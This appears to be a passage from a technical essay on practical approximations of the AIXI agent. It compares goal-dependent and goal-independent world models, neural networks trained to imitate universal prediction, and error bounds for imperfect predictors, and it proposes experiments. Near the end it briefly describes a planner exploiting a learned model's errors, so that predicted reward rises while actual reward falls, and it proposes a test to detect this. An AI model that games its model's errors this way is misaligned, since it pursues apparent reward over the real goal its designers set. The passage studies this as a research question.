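Hutter's feature reinforcement learning, also from 2009, uses the goal to decide what the agent should remember. It searches for the function that reduces each history to a state and gives the shortest code for the states and rewards together. Since this code doesn't have to reproduce the observations, the function can ignore a lamp that has nothing to do with the rewards. An ordinary planner then works with the states.

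U-Tree, one of the agents that Veness and colleagues compared with their own MC-AIXI-CTW, works similarly. It divides a state in two only when doing so improves its predictions of future reward. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate and can greatly speed up learning, but U-Tree can also settle on a poor set of states and never recover. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as U-Tree in every domain where the researchers compared the two.

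Compress and Control, a 2015 method by Veness, Hutter and others, uses a compression program to estimate returns. It models the situations that came before each level of return, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose returns of 0 and 1 are equally common after some action. If the current screen has a probability of 0.03 among the situations that led to 1 and 0.01 among those that led to 0, the estimated return is 3/4. The method estimated returns well enough to play some Atari games, even with models too limited to capture how the games worked.

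| Design | What the model predicts | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Every bit of the percept | Tree search |
| Feature reinforcement learning | States selected for compact descriptions of states and rewards | Planning over those states |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and the search's choices | Tree search |
| Compress and Control | Situations that precede each return | Highest estimated return |
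| AIQI-CTW | Returns | Highest estimated return, with some random actions |

Only the first model is independent of the goal in its design. Even there, the agent's actions determine which data it receives.

### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

Instead of fitting the model to a goal, one can try to build a predictor that predicts well on every kind of data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran randomly generated programs on a simple universal machine and trained neural networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that fully minimised its loss on such data would make the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of the programs. This mixture would approach Solomonoff's as the limits on program length, running time and output length grew.

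They first tested networks on data for which CTW is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched CTW, and an LSTM, another type of network, came close. Networks trained on the random programs were also slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Larger networks generally did better.

Transformers trained on 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs did better. Each Pacman cycle takes 26 bits, so 256 bits would cover fewer than ten cycles. Grau-Moya and colleagues built only predictors, with no actions or planner. Such a network would suit tree search in one respect, because its trained weights stay fixed while it adapts to the symbols it has seen. Removing the imagined symbols would therefore undo what it learned from them.

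Genewein, Grau-Moya and others continued this work in 2026 and left open what happens when training is imperfect. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a partial answer. Let $\eta$ be a trained predictor's total extra log loss over the whole sequence, compared with the ideal mixture. The extra squared error, averaged over environments by weight, is at most $0.69\,\eta$, but in a single environment of weight $w$ it can be on the order of $\eta/w$.

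For example, suppose an opening sequence has probability one in a million under the mixture, and the trained predictor matches the mixture except that it guesses the 10,000 bits after this opening at random. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with this opening, each random guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, or 5,000 in total. If the environment's weight is also one in a million, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most about 14.

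Li and Teng consider only passive prediction, but their result suggests that a planner could perform very poorly. It can seek out situations that were rare in training, where a low average loss is weak evidence of the predictor's accuracy. The result also weakens the earlier claim that prediction hardly depends on the reference machine. If the complexities that two machines assign to any environment differ by at most seven bits, the bound for switching between them multiplies $\eta$ by up to $4^7$, or 16,384.

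They suggest giving important kinds of task a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, its average extra error is of the order of $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare it was before. This would help a planner whose needs we know in advance, but it also makes the predictor depend on what its designers want to use it for. (AI tools drafted the proofs, which Li and Teng say they checked and revised.)

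### Separate parts or joint training

The best reason to keep the parts separate is that a model of whole percepts can be reused for a new goal, as AIXI's could with the lamp in the two-step environment. This advantage depends on how accurate the model is in the situations that matter for the new goal. In the example with the doors, Model A was the better predictor overall, but its prediction about the right door misled the planner.

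Separate models are also easier to inspect. We can compare MC-AIXI-CTW's predictions with the percepts that arrive, but MuZero's internal states don't have to correspond to anything we can observe. A world model may still be partly recoverable. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* studies how to extract one from an agent's action values, policy and rewards, but the result may not be unique because different models can produce the same values.

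A separate predictor can also learn from another agent's behaviour without assuming that it will behave the same way. AIQI failed to do this in Kim and Lee's two-step example. But *VPFlow* learns from recorded data with a model that only has to get values right, so using such data doesn't require modelling every percept.

Joint training makes better use of limited memory and data, because the model doesn't need to learn details that never affect a decision. In Eysenbach and colleagues' joint training method, every improvement to the model or the policy also raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Their algorithm, loosely based on this bound, was competitive with earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration was hard.

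These advantages apply when learning is limited, and they may disappear as learning continues indefinitely. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for linear models, learning values directly and calculating them from a learned model give the same solution. It also bounds the error in those values by the model's errors about rewards and dynamics, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that multiplier is 100. The bound uses the largest error in predicted reward, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error.

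I think there is a stronger case for joint training when the goal is fixed and computation is scarce, and for separate training when the goal is likely to change. We don't yet know how large either advantage is for approximations of AIXI.

### Measurements that would help to decide

We could train several predictors on the same data, rank them by prediction loss, and connect each one to the same planner. If the ranking by reward matched the ranking by loss for several goals, engineers could choose the predictor without knowing the goal. If each goal favoured a different predictor, they would have to design the predictor and planner together.

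A second test would keep the predictor fixed and increase search effort. If predicted reward kept rising while actual reward fell, the planner would be exploiting the model's errors. The experimenters should also measure prediction error in the situations the planner chooses, because average error on old data could stay low throughout.

We could measure the value of reuse by changing the goal without allowing new experience, as in the lamp test, but letting a jointly trained agent retrain on its stored data. We would then compare the agents' rewards and count the computation used in retraining. Kim and Lee's domains would be a reasonable place to start, provided both agents received the same amount of experience and ran until their scores stopped improving.
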